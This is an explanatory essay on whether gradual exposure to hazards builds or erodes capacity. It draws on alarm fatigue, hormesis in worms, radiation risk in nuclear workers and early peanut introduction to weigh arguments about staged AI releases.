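# When gradual exposure to a hazard builds a society's capacity and when it does harm

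## What does it mean to say that exposure builds capacity?

Gradual exposure to a hazard is contact with something harmful in small or slowly rising amounts. It sometimes leaves people better able to cope with more of the same, sometimes makes them more easily hurt, and sometimes just wears them down. Toxicologists, immunologists, psychologists and disaster researchers have all studied what determines which outcome occurs, mostly in separate literatures and with vocabularies that only partly overlap.

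Artificial intelligence has made the question a practical one. OpenAI releases its systems in steps of rising capability, partly to "give society time to adapt to changes", as it puts it in *How we think about safety and alignment*. A spokesman for the nonprofit Public Citizen took the opposite view, saying that the company releases things and apologises afterwards (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*). Both could be right, because some people can learn from a release that injures others. Judging between them requires being clear about what "builds capacity" means.

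### Basic terms

A hazard is a process, agent or technology that can cause harm. *Definition: Hazard*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), is about as broad, covering human activities as well as natural processes but not armed conflict. The noise in a joinery workshop is an everyday hazard that can help explain most of the other terms.

Dose is how much of a hazard somebody is exposed to, measured by strength, duration and frequency. In the workshop, that means how loud the saw is, how long it runs and on how many days. These can vary independently, so a fairly quiet machine that runs all day may give a bigger dose than a loud one that runs for a minute.

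A joiner who works at a loud saw hardly notices it after a few weeks. This is habituation, a weaker reaction to a repeated stimulus, whether or not the danger has fallen. *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard scientific definition, from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues, which excludes reactions that weaken because the senses or muscles are tired. Meanwhile, the joiner's hearing may be getting worse. Loud sound kills cells in the inner ear that do not grow back, so each noisy day adds to the earlier loss. This is accumulated damage, harm that adds up over successive exposures because nothing repairs it in between. Habituation makes such damage harder to notice.

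Sensitization is a lasting change caused by exposure that raises the harm from later exposure, or the reaction to it. EBSCO's *Habituation and sensitization* gives the example of soft sounds that seem sharper after a gunshot. That effect may be brief, but some people with noise-damaged ears find ordinary sounds painful for years. Adaptation is a lasting change caused by exposure that lowers the harm from later exposure. A joiner who buys ear defenders after an evening of ringing ears, and keeps wearing them, has adapted. Adaptation can also happen without a decision, as when a guitarist develops calluses.

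Societal capacity is the ability of people and institutions to foresee, withstand, recover from and adjust to a hazard. For workshop noise, it consists of legal limits, inspectors, hearing clinics and engineers who can build a quieter saw. For the risks of AI, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, distinguish "coping capacity", which helps right after a shock (stockpiled medicines, for example), from "adaptive capacity", which covers slower measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They treat vulnerability, meaning background conditions like poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services, separately. When they applied the framework to Australia, they found several things the country could improve, but they could not easily tell whether its capacity was adequate, because nobody had defined an ideal state or scored other countries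 in the same way. To say that exposure builds capacity is to claim that capacity changes over time, and researchers can barely measure it at a single date.

### Getting used to a hazard is not adapting to it

According to *Habituation to pain*, researchers in some fields have used the word "adaptation" for what others call habituation. This causes some confusion, because we detect habituation by measuring how people react to a hazard, and adaptation by measuring how much it harms them. A man who has learned to sleep through a faulty smoke alarm is no safer from fire, and if one starts, he is in more danger than his neighbours.

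Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital and timed how long a nurse took to come and look when a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward called for any action. In the study's statistical model, ward nurses took 7.7 minutes to respond if the same patient's equipment had given fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes if it had given 80 or more. In intensive care, the time rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes.

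In the raw ward data, the median response was no slower after the most alarms than after the fewest, but the slowest responses took longer. The time by which nurses had answered nine in ten alarms rose from 25 minutes to 64. The sample was also too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were, so workload could account for part of the effect.

The nurses were arguably behaving sensibly. HealthDay reported on a study of 100 patients, also led by Bonafide, in which about half of one percent of more than 11,000 alarms needed action. Slow responses endangered none of the patients, and Bonafide said the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. If so, they had learned to sort alarms, which is much closer to adaptation. But only about 55 alarms needed action, so a rare disaster would be unlikely to show up among them.

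*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of varying quality and found reports of patients who died after nurses worn out by alarms failed to respond to warnings of a low heart rate. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a patient whose blood pressure dropped suddenly while a colleague's back was turned. Someone had silenced the alarm, and the patient lived but recovered poorly. Reacting less to alarms counts as adaptation only if people react less to the false ones and still respond to the real ones, and nobody can tell whether this has happened from how calm people are.

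Habituation to one stressor can even accompany sensitization to another. *Chronic Unpredictable Mild Stress Model of Depression*, a review of stress experiments on animals, describes rats that had lived through chronic cold. When experimenters then restrained them for the first time, the rats released more stress hormone than usual. The experimenters would have missed this if they had tested the rats only with cold.

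### Three claims that people run together

"Exposure builds capacity" can mean at least three things, and people often offer evidence for one of them in support of another.

The weakest claim, which might be called the spreading claim, is that a given total dose does less harm in small portions than all at once. Testing it requires two groups who receive the same total at different speeds. Whether it holds depends on how harm grows with dose. If a dose d causes harm h(d) and people recover fully between portions, splitting a total dose D into n equal portions causes a total harm of n × h(D/n). If harm grows with the square of the dose, ten units at once cause 100 units of harm, while ten portions of one unit cause only 10. If harm is proportional to dose, spreading changes nothing. Spreading makes things worse when the first bit does most of the damage, just as ten one-minute phone calls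 disrupt writing more than one ten-minute call. Without recovery between portions, the damage accumulates, and the advantage of going slowly can disappear.

The learning claim is that people come out of an exposure with knowledge or skills they did not have before. A before-and-after comparison shows that they learned. To show that they needed the exposure, we must compare them with people who spent the same time and effort learning from another source, such as a drill, a laboratory test or a neighbour's bad experience. For example, a family can learn to keep a lid by the cooker from having a pan of oil catch fire or from reading a fire-safety leaflet.

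The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of human extinction from AI, published one objection to OpenAI's approach. *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that nobody is obliged to run an experiment likely to kill everyone just because the result would be informative. People can also reason from theory and from what they have already observed. The objection doesn't apply to small, survivable exposures, but it does mean that a society can learn from exposure only if the learners survive it.

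Most people take "exposure builds capacity" to mean the strengthening claim, that exposure leaves the exposed party stronger than if it had never met the hazard. Testing this claim requires comparing exposed people with similar people who were never exposed, when both groups face the later hazard. Vaccine trials are the model for this, because the organisers randomly assign people to vaccine or placebo and then wait to see who falls ill. Hormesis, in which a low dose of something benefits an organism that a high dose would harm, is also a strengthening claim.

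Any of these can be true without the others. Drinking a bottle of whisky over a month is better than drinking it in an evening, but no better than not drinking it at all. Which claim a defender of gradual exposure needs depends on what would happen otherwise. If the whole dose is coming regardless, it may be enough to show that spreading it out reduces the harm. If the people who set the pace could also withhold the dose, or delay it until others had prepared, then showing that gradual exposure is better than sudden exposure does little to justify it.

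### Counting only those who came through

The strengthening claim is particularly open to survivorship bias, the error of looking only at those who came through. In the words of the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, "the dead don't often get to tell their side of the story". In Plus's account of the standard example, from the Second World War, analysts found that bombers returning from missions were damaged mostly on the wings and tail, and proposed to reinforce those parts. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that they were looking only at the planes that had made it home. Planes hit elsewhere had presumably crashed, so the parts that looked undamaged on the returning bombers were the ones that needed armour.

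The same mistake can make exposure appear to build capacity when it has not. Imagine 100 firms, of which 50 keep good back-ups of their files. A wave of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) bankrupts 30 of the 50 firms without back-ups. Of the 70 firms left, 50 have back-ups, so the share has risen from 50% to 71%. An observer who surveyed firms before and after might conclude that the attack had taught them to prepare, even though no firm had changed anything. Researchers can avoid this mistake by following everyone who was there at the start and counting the losses.

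In a narrow sense, the business sector as a whole is better protected now, since selection can strengthen a population without strengthening any of its members. But the improvement came about through the 30 bankruptcies, and any assessment of the exposure should count them. A survey of how well people have adjusted to chatbots would likewise leave out those who gave up on them and those who died. Ortutay and O'Brien describe lawsuits, filed in November 2025, whose plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for harm to seven people, four of whom died by suicide. The courts had not yet ruled on what caused those deaths, but a survey of current users could not help them decide.

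### Why a society is not an organism

When someone cuts a finger, the blood clots and the skin closes without anybody deciding that it should. Evolution produced these repair systems because animals met wounds over and over for an immense number of generations, and those that healed badly left fewer descendants. The price of the adaptation was paid long ago, by others. (This is selection again, with the losses safely in the past.)

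A society has very little automatic adaptation of this kind. People have to notice the harm, decide what to do about it, pay for the response, build it and keep it working. UNDRR's *Definition: Capacity* makes this last point when it states that coping takes continuing awareness, resources and good management, in normal times as well as in disasters. Altman and Pachocki (2026), two of OpenAI's leaders, write in *Built for broad benefit* that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests around them. Collisions gave people a reason to create these safeguards, but did not produce them automatically, as pressure on a fingertip produces a callus.

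A second difference is easier to overlook. When someone cuts a finger and learns to be careful with knives, the same person is hurt and learns. In a society, the people who are hurt and the people who learn are often different, and those who gain protection may be a third group. After OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, users made videos of dead celebrities and other public figures. Their families and an actors' union protested, and within weeks the company had reached agreements with the family of Martin Luther King Jr. and with the actor Bryan Cranston, his union and talent agencies. "That's all well and good if you're famous," Public Citizen's J.B. Branch told Ortutay and O'Brien. Branch, who is not neutral because he wanted the product withdrawn, said that women were still being harassed with fetish videos that got past the app's restrictions. The episode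 does show that a company can learn quickly from a release, but the quickest protection went to people with estates, agents and a union.

Medicine has faced the same split between those who bear the risk and those who gain the knowledge. Notorious abuses led to rules for experiments on human beings, including the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979. Linnet Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, argues that generative AI amounts to an experiment on the public without such checks, and that much current regulation leaves the people being experimented on responsible for safety.

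### The work that adaptation takes

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a useful description of what a society has to do in place of healing. By adaptation they mean reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. They think that some of it happens spontaneously, but that it usually takes deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths, for instance, fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and not only because people on foot grew more careful. The effort takes the form of a cycle:

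1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Implement the suitable ones and measure whether they work, then start again with the risks that remain.

They call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to run this cycle. Responses can come at three points. Phishing emails, for example, trick employees into giving away access to a firm's computers. The firm can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence), or limit the damage once an intruder is in, such as by planting false documents among the real ones (remedy). Sometimes the right response does not exist yet and someone has to invent it, as engineers did with the airbag.

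Exposure enters the cycle mainly as one of several sources of information for the first step. Bernardi and colleagues list four kinds of information: what people can learn before developers build a system, what they can learn before its release, how people use it afterwards, and reports of incidents. Only the last two require people outside the laboratory to encounter the system. They also mention that two American government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread, so some adaptation came before exposure. They recommend staged release because it gives society more time. They agree with OpenAI that time is valuable, but in their scheme people must use it.

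Societies often fail to use what they learn from exposure to a hazard. They took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and ignorance was not the main obstacle during those further decades of exposure. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why known remedies go unused: the people who would have to act do not share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack the money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate. They expect AI to be harder than smoking in at least two respects. Harms from AI are often difficult to trace because their causes are indirect, and new problems may arrive faster than institutions can deal with the old ones. Some damage may also be impossible to undo. For example, they suggest that a large disruption of the labour market could cause enough hardship and anger to destabilise a society, leaving it with a much harder problem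 than it would have faced in the early stages of automation.

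## When does a small dose of poison, heat or radiation strengthen an organism?

The claim that exposure to a hazard can build strength is easiest to test in organisms, because they adapt partly without deciding to. In many experiments, worms or seedlings exposed to a mild stress later withstood a harsher one better than unexposed ones did. Fairly small changes in the dose, the timing or the animal's age can remove or reverse this advantage.

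### The two-phase curve

In the late 1880s in Greifswald, Germany, Hugo Schulz found that small amounts of disinfectant sped up the metabolism of yeast, while larger amounts slowed it and eventually killed the cells. Southam and Ehrlich named this effect hormesis in 1943, according to *Novel Perspective of Hormesis in Evolution* (Vargas-Hernandez, Munguia-Fragozo and colleagues, 2025).

In hormesis, a substance that is toxic at high doses is helpful at low ones. Seedlings given a little weedkiller in their water, for example, may grow taller than untreated seedlings. As the dose rises, the extra height peaks and then shrinks to nothing at the toxic threshold, above which the weedkiller stunts them. Without hormesis, doses below the threshold would have no effect on height. *Hormesis* (Calabrese, Pressman and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual peak at 30 to 60% above untreated controls, and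 the helpful doses at one-twentieth to one-tenth of the threshold. So if the weedkiller begins to stunt seedlings at 100 milligrams per litre, the best dose might be 5 to 10 milligrams per litre, and seedlings that would have grown to 10 centimetres might reach 13 to 16. The range of helpful doses often spans more than 50-fold, and in a few per cent of reported cases more than 1,000-fold.

Edward Calabrese, the toxicologist who did most to revive the idea, thinks that hormesis occurs in microbes, plants and animals, whatever the stress or the response measured. He and his colleagues blame its long neglect partly on Schulz, who claimed to have found the principle behind homeopathy, and partly on the modest size of the effect, which makes it hard to detect. But when an effect is small, researchers can also mistake random variation for it. One of their examples is farmed tilapia that ate aloe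 vera extract. In the first studies, only one blood measure changed by a statistically significant amount, and only in the larger fish, though others followed the expected pattern. Later studies by other teams did find faster growth at low doses. The effect on the fish may well be real, but results from aloe vera are weak evidence about poisons in general.

A dose that benefits one organism may harm another. Schulz reported that low doses of veratrine, a plant poison, could help the bacteria that cause salmonellosis to grow, which is hormesis for the bacteria but bad for the patient. Vargas-Hernandez and colleagues point out that researchers nearly always measure groups. Individuals differ in tolerance, so a dose that helps the average member may already be hurting some of the others.

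### How a mild injury leaves a surplus of protection

Heat is the best-studied case, and the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. Mild heat makes some of the proteins in a cell lose their shape, so that they stop working.
2. The damage sets off a stress signal. In particular, a protein called HSF-1 switches on a set of protective genes.
3. The cell makes large amounts of heat-shock proteins, which help damaged proteins to refold. It also steps up autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own worn parts.
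4. The heat ends and the cell clears the damage, but many of the new proteins remain. For a while the cell has more protection than it needs, and a second bout of heat does less harm.

Extra protective protein can remain in an organism after the signal to make it has faded. *Molecular insights into diverse heat hormesis regimens in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Chang, Heinke and Lee, 2026) reports that one protective protein stayed abundant for at least 48 hours, although the genetic instructions for making it returned to their normal level after about 24. Heat can also leave chemical marks on the packaging of DNA, which change how readily a cell switches on its protective genes the next time.

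At higher doses the defences saturate, damage occurs faster than the cell can repair it, and the dose-response curve turns downwards. A dose does good on balance only if the extra protection prevents more harm than the dose caused. This can happen if a severe stress follows while the protection lasts, or if the protection also deals with damage that was going to happen anyway, such as the proteins that clump together as an animal ages.

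### What happened to the worms

Chang and colleagues reviewed three decades of experiments on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that laboratories usually keep at 15 to 20 °C. In the typical design, called preconditioning or priming, researchers expose young adult worms to mild heat, let them recover, and then expose them to a temperature high enough to kill many of them.

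In the clearest example, Cypser and Johnson exposed worms to 35 °C for different lengths of time, then gave them 12 hours to recover before testing how well they survived heat. Worms exposed for one or two hours survived better than unexposed worms, with the largest gain at two hours. Three hours brought no benefit, and longer exposure reduced survival. In a strain that becomes sterile when warm, one or two hours of exposure also lengthened lifespan, three made no difference and four shortened it.

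The range of helpful exposure times widens at lower temperatures. At 30 °C, worms lived longer after 6, 12 or 24 hours of priming. Whether 25 °C helps or harms depends on how long the exposure lasts. A single day at that temperature shortly before adulthood lengthened worms' lives, but worms kept at 25 °C throughout life die sooner than worms kept at 20 °C.

Two findings suggest that priming strengthened individual worms, rather than just killing the weaker ones and leaving a tougher group behind, as the ransomware did when it bankrupted the firms without back-ups. Researchers found that protective proteins rose after priming, so individual worms had changed. And priming no longer helped when experimenters disabled genes needed for autophagy, although it would presumably have killed weak worms just as effectively.

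Repeated exposure also helped. Olsen and colleagues warmed worms to 33 °C for four hours at a time. Worms warmed on days 1, 5, 9 and 13 of adulthood gained more lifespan than worms warmed two or three times, and those gained more than worms warmed once. But the gains did not simply add up, perhaps partly because the response fades with age. A single session on day 5 or 9 still lengthened life, while one on day 13 did not. Heat produced about a hundredth as much of one protective protein in old worms as in young ones.

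Some of the protection carried over to other hazards. Worms primed with heat survived cadmium, a toxic metal, better than unprimed worms, and in other experiments they coped better with lack of oxygen or with infection. Protection against cadmium depended on some of the same regulators and heat-shock proteins as protection against heat. This suggests protection carries over when the same defences work against both hazards, and gives no reason to expect it otherwise.

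The closest mammalian evidence comes from rats. Thirty days at 34 °C protected their hearts against both severe heat and a temporary loss of blood supply, but rats tested immediately after two hours at 34 °C had no such protection. After one or two months back at a normal temperature, the acclimatised rats were as vulnerable as rats that had never been warm. However, two more days of warmth restored their protection, so they had kept the ability to rebuild it quickly.

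Priming also reduced the total number of eggs worms laid, mostly because they laid few during the heat, and tests of heat survival do not measure this loss. Worms with no functioning reproductive tissue, which live long anyway, survived heat better after priming but did not live any longer. Chang's group therefore suspects that priming extends the lives of ordinary worms partly because the heat interrupts reproduction. If so, some of the apparent gain in strength comes at the expense of reproduction. The evidence is mixed, though, because the heat-sensitive strain in Cypser and Johnson's experiment was also sterile and did live longer after priming.

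The worm already had its repair genes before the experimenter raised the heat. A town with a fire brigade may well hire more crew after a small fire and keep them until its budget is cut, but a town without a brigade will not create one in the 12 hours after the fire. The experiments therefore offer a society some guidance, mostly about conditions. A small dose can help when a working response already exists, the exposure stops, and there is time to recover. The experiments give no reason to think that exposure creates the response, and they provide no way to calculate what dose would suit a town.

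### The arithmetic of splitting a dose

The worms benefited from exposure, which is much more than the claim about spreading out a dose requires. The table uses the earlier example of 10 units of dose, with complete recovery between portions, and adds two more ways harm might grow with dose.

| Harm from a single dose d | One dose of 10 | Ten doses of 1 | A hundred doses of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
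| d (proportional) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| d² (square) | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| d + d² (mixed) | 110 | 20 | 11 |
| d² − 2d (hormetic) | 80 | −10 | −19 |

In the first two rows, the total harm never falls below zero, the level for someone who was never exposed, however finely the dose is split. In the mixed case, splitting the dose removes most of the squared part of the harm and leaves the proportional part unchanged, so the harm can approach 10 but never fall below it.

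Only the last row shows a benefit. A dose of 1 leaves the organism better off than no dose, a dose of 2 makes no difference, and anything larger does harm. Small portions help here because the harm curve falls below zero at low doses, not because of splitting itself. Showing that exposure strengthens an organism therefore requires finding doses at which harm is below zero.

The figure of −19 is suspect because it would make a hundred minute doses almost twice as good as ten small ones. In practice, a minute dose may be too weak to trigger any response, and Olsen's worms gained less from each extra session than simple addition would predict. The table also assumes equal doses. Doses that keep rising are a harder problem, because the organism has to adapt faster than the dose grows.

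### Radiation, where the damage may not heal

A worm's cells clear most heat damage within hours. Radiation is harder to judge because it can break or alter DNA, and a faulty repair may cause cancer decades later. If some faults are permanent, the damage from small doses adds up no matter how far apart the doses are.

Most radiation rules are based on the linear no-threshold model (the first row of the table), which states that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the total dose, so even the smallest dose adds some risk. A rival view holds that radiation below some threshold has no effect. Advocates of hormesis go further and argue that low doses protect, which would make them worth having.

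For decades the main evidence on radiation came from the Life Span Study, which follows 86,611 survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who were exposed all at once. Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues (2021) stress in *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* that nuclear workers receive their radiation gradually over a career. Comparing the two groups is therefore about as close as researchers can come to testing in humans whether spreading out a dose changes its effect.

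The International Nuclear Workers' Study (INWORKS) covers 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States who spent at least a year in radiation work and whose employers monitored their exposure. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024) reports that 103,553 of them died during an average follow-up of about 35 years, 28,089 from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues). The study uses the dose to the colon for solid cancers as a group, and this averaged 17.7 milligray, a measure of absorbed radiation, over a worker's whole career. For the kind of radiation most of these workers received, that equals 1.77 rem, the unit used in American rules, or about a third of what an American worker may legally receive in one year.

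Employers tend to hire healthy people, so comparing nuclear workers with the general public could make radiation look protective when it is not. The researchers instead compared workers with higher and lower doses, adjusting for age, sex, country, year of birth, social class and length of employment. They found an excess relative rate of 0.52 per gray (90% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.77), meaning that one gray would raise the rate of death from solid cancer by 52%. Few workers received close to one gray. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, the increase at the average dose is about 0.9%, so researchers need hundreds of thousands of people to detect it.

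Smoking and asbestos could bias such a study if the workers with higher doses also smoked more or handled more asbestos. *Low dose exposure to ionising radiation and cancer risk* (2023), a review by ARPANSA, the Australian radiation regulator, explains that the researchers checked for this by leaving out cancers of the lung and its lining. In Daniels and colleagues' figures, leaving out lung cancer lowers the estimate only slightly, to 0.46. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (2018), a British analysis by Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, found a lower estimate of 0.28 per sievert (here equivalent to a gray) for all cancers except leukaemia among 167,003 workers, but the confidence interval was still above zero. This evidence is only partly independent, because the British workers in INWORKS come from the same registry.

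Spreading the dose over a career did not clearly lower the risk per unit of dose. In *INWORKS*, the Canadian nuclear regulator CNSC compares the bomb survivors, at 0.37 per gray in a 2012 analysis and 0.44 in one from 2022, with the workers, at 0.52. The INWORKS researchers found no sign of a lower risk per unit of dose at low dose rates, according to BMJ Group's press release, *Findings should inform rules on workplace protection from low-dose radiation, say researchers*. The groups differ in many ways besides the speed of exposure, since the survivors include many women and children and the workers are 87% male. The intervals are also wide enough to allow a moderate advantage for slow exposure. Still, the data look much more like the first row of the table than the second.

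### Could low doses of radiation still be good for people?

If hormesis held for cancer in these workers, the link between dose and cancer should weaken or reverse at the smallest doses. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, from 2 Minute Medicine, reports an estimated slope of 0.97 per gray for doses below 200 milligray and 1.12 (interval 0.45 to 1.80) for doses below 100. If anything, the slope was steeper at lower doses, but the intervals overlap too much to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

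Below 20 milligray, the study lacks the statistical power to distinguish between harm, no effect and benefit. The estimate was 1.30 per gray, with an interval from −1.33 to 4.06. At the lower end, 20 milligray would reduce deaths from solid cancer by about 2.7%. INWORKS therefore does not rule out hormesis in this range, but the benefit would have to be far smaller than the 30 to 60% that Calabrese and colleagues give as typical, unless it peaks at a dose so small that a straight line fitted across the range would not show it.

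The case for hormesis therefore relies on laboratory research. Calabrese and colleagues list fewer tumours and better tolerance of radiation among the reported benefits of low doses of various agents. Hardly anyone disputes that cells step up repair in response to low doses of radiation, but researchers disagree about whether this does more than offset part of the new damage. For a dose to be beneficial overall, the response would have to undo all the harm from the dose and also prevent some cancers that would have occurred anyway. An increase in repair activity in cultured cells is not enough to show that this happens.

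Defenders of the linear model also lack direct evidence at very low doses. About a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers, so a tiny increase is too small to detect, and defenders have to extrapolate from doses with a visible effect. Their best theoretical argument is that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair worked perfectly at low doses, or if a single track of radiation through a cell could do no harm. Neither seems likely. This is an argument against a completely safe dose, but it leaves open how large the risk from a very small dose is.

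### What American regulators kept and what they dropped

The dispute reached the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2015 through three petitions. The petitioners argued that low doses of radiation benefit people. They asked the NRC to abandon the linear model, raise the annual limit for workers from 5 to 10 rem, apply the same limit to the public, and end the stricter limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021, saying there was "no compelling evidence" that hormesis could serve as a basis for radiation protection.

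In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider, stating that the linear model and the rule built on it "lack sound scientific basis", as Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. The rule, known as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), requires hospitals, power stations and laboratories to keep doses down even when they are well within the legal limits.

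The NRC published its response, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, as a proposed rule in July 2026. The agency kept the linear model, which it called the most appropriate available, and found no consensus on any threshold for cancer. According to an analysis it cited, a threshold, if one exists, would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit for workers. The agency kept the standard annual limits at 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public.

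It proposed to drop ALARA because, in its view, licensees had come to treat "reasonably achievable" as a demand to cut every dose they could, without a stopping point. A "graded approach" would replace it, with particular doses triggering particular duties. According to Zhang, employers would have to train workers who expect more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. Below the legal limit, employers could decline further protection if it cost too much. An example of a reasonable ceiling is $5,200 for each rem spared to one person.

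Some of the proposed changes would permit higher doses outright. A worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the five-year average stayed below it, according to *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026). Facilities could also apply for higher limits on public exposure in particular cases. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told the magazine that the proposal was generally consistent with current science, but that the NRC had not acknowledged key studies supporting the linear model. He considered the expected savings to industry, about $9.5 million a year, "quite small".

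The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was only removing ambiguity, according to McDermott (2026) in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical basis for the change. The comment period closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the date for the final rule.

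The NRC concedes that cells probably adapt to low doses, but it did not propose treating such doses as beneficial. Its argument is about how much to spend on avoiding a small harm. For instance, it would raise the public's yearly dose limit for radioactive releases from 10 to 25 thousandths of a rem. It estimates, as quoted in Nuclear News, that this would raise extra fatal cancers over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people, roughly in proportion to the dose.

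## When does the immune system learn to tolerate, to defend or to overreact?

Immune protection tends to be narrower and much longer-lasting than what worms and rats gained from mild heat. Someone who had measles at five will almost certainly not catch it at seventy, but is no safer from chickenpox. Immune memory can also do harm. It can cause a severe reaction to a harmless food, and in dengue fever it can make a second infection worse than the first.

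### How immune memory forms

The body contains an enormous variety of B cells and T cells, two kinds of white blood cell. Each has receptors that fit only certain molecular shapes. When a new virus arrives, very few cells have receptors that fit it, but those few multiply. The B cells release antibodies, proteins that stick to the virus and can stop it from entering cells, while T cells kill infected cells or stimulate other immune cells. Most of these cells die once the infection is over. Those that remain, called memory cells, help the body respond faster if the virus returns.

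Blood tests show the head start in dengue, a mosquito-borne tropical disease. In a first infection, the longest-lasting antibodies reach a low level by the end of the first week and then climb slowly. In people who have had dengue before, these antibodies rise steeply within the first week, according to *Dengue Vaccine* (Paz-Bailey, Adams and colleagues, 2021), a report of the committee that advises the American government on vaccines.

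Immune memory can lead to tolerance as well as attack, because the immune system can learn to actively hold back from attacking a particular substance. Without tolerance, it would react against ordinary food. An allergy occurs when the body defends itself against something harmless. Peanut protein can lead to either tolerance or allergy, depending largely on how and when a child first encounters it.

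### Peanuts in the mouth and peanuts on the skin

*Emerging diagnostic and therapeutic opportunities in food allergy* (Balsiger, Würgler and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes of exposure, one of which is through the gut. When a baby eats peanut butter, some of the protein crosses the gut lining, and immune cells carry it to nearby lymph nodes and present it to T cells. Some of these become regulatory T cells, which travel back to the gut wall and suppress immune attacks on peanut protein.

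In skin broken by eczema, damaged cells release chemical alarm signals, and immune cells that pick up peanut protein there push T cells towards an allergic response. Those T cells cause B cells to make a type of antibody called IgE, which attaches to immune cells called mast cells. Mast cells are full of histamine and similar chemicals. When the child later eats a peanut, its protein links the IgE molecules together, and the mast cells release these chemicals. The result ranges from hives to anaphylaxis, a whole-body reaction that can kill.

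The dual-allergen exposure hypothesis holds that eating a food tends to produce tolerance to it, while contact with it through inflamed skin tends to produce allergy. *Early-life risk factors which govern pro-allergic immunity* points out that this would explain why many children react to a food the first time they are known to eat it. They must already have been exposed to it in some other way. *Decoding Early Clues* (Dumycz, Szczukocka and colleagues, 2025) reports that household studies have found more peanut allergy among infants whose homes had more peanut protein in the dust, especially if the infants had eczema or an inherited weakness of the skin barrier. Experimenters have also produced food allergy in mice by stripping the skin with sticky tape and applying egg protein to it.

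Attempts to prevent food allergy by protecting the skin have had mixed results. In the trials that Balsiger's group reviewed, early treatment of eczema with steroid creams reduced food allergy at age two. But in two large trials, ordinary moisturisers prevented neither eczema nor food allergy, and Dumycz and colleagues warn that moisturisers may raise the risk, probably because food protein gets in through the skin. The evidence is much stronger for the other half of the hypothesis, that eating a food leads to tolerance.

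### The advice to avoid peanuts, and the trial that reversed it

For about a decade, official advice was to keep peanuts away from infants at high risk of allergy. British guidelines recommended this in 1998 and American ones in 2000. In *David Stukus, MD, on how early allergen introduction lowers food allergy risk* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2025), the paediatrician recalls the American version as no milk until age one, no eggs until two, and no peanuts or seafood until three. The idea was reasonable, since nobody can react to a food they never eat, but studies kept failing to show that avoidance prevented allergy, and the advice lapsed in 2008. Peanut allergy kept becoming more common in the meantime. That does not prove that the advice caused the increase, because worry about rising allergy was one reason for giving it.

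A comparison between countries suggested that the advice might be backwards. Jewish children in Britain were ten times as likely to have a peanut allergy as Israeli children with similar ancestry. British babies seldom ate peanuts in their first year, whereas Israeli babies usually started at about seven months. The two countries also differ in other ways, so the researchers then ran an experiment.

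*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) describes the Learning Early about Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial of 640 British infants aged between four and eleven months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. The researchers randomly assigned each infant either to avoid peanuts until age five or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, over three or more meals and usually as a puffed maize snack. At five, they gave nearly all the children peanut under supervision to see whether they reacted.

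Among infants whose skin test showed no reaction to peanut at the start, 13.7% of those told to avoid peanuts were allergic to them at age five, compared with 1.9% of those told to eat them. Among infants whose skin test showed a slight reaction, the rates were 35.3% and 10.6%. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* reports combined rates of 17.2% and 3.2%, or about one case prevented for every seven infants told to eat peanuts.

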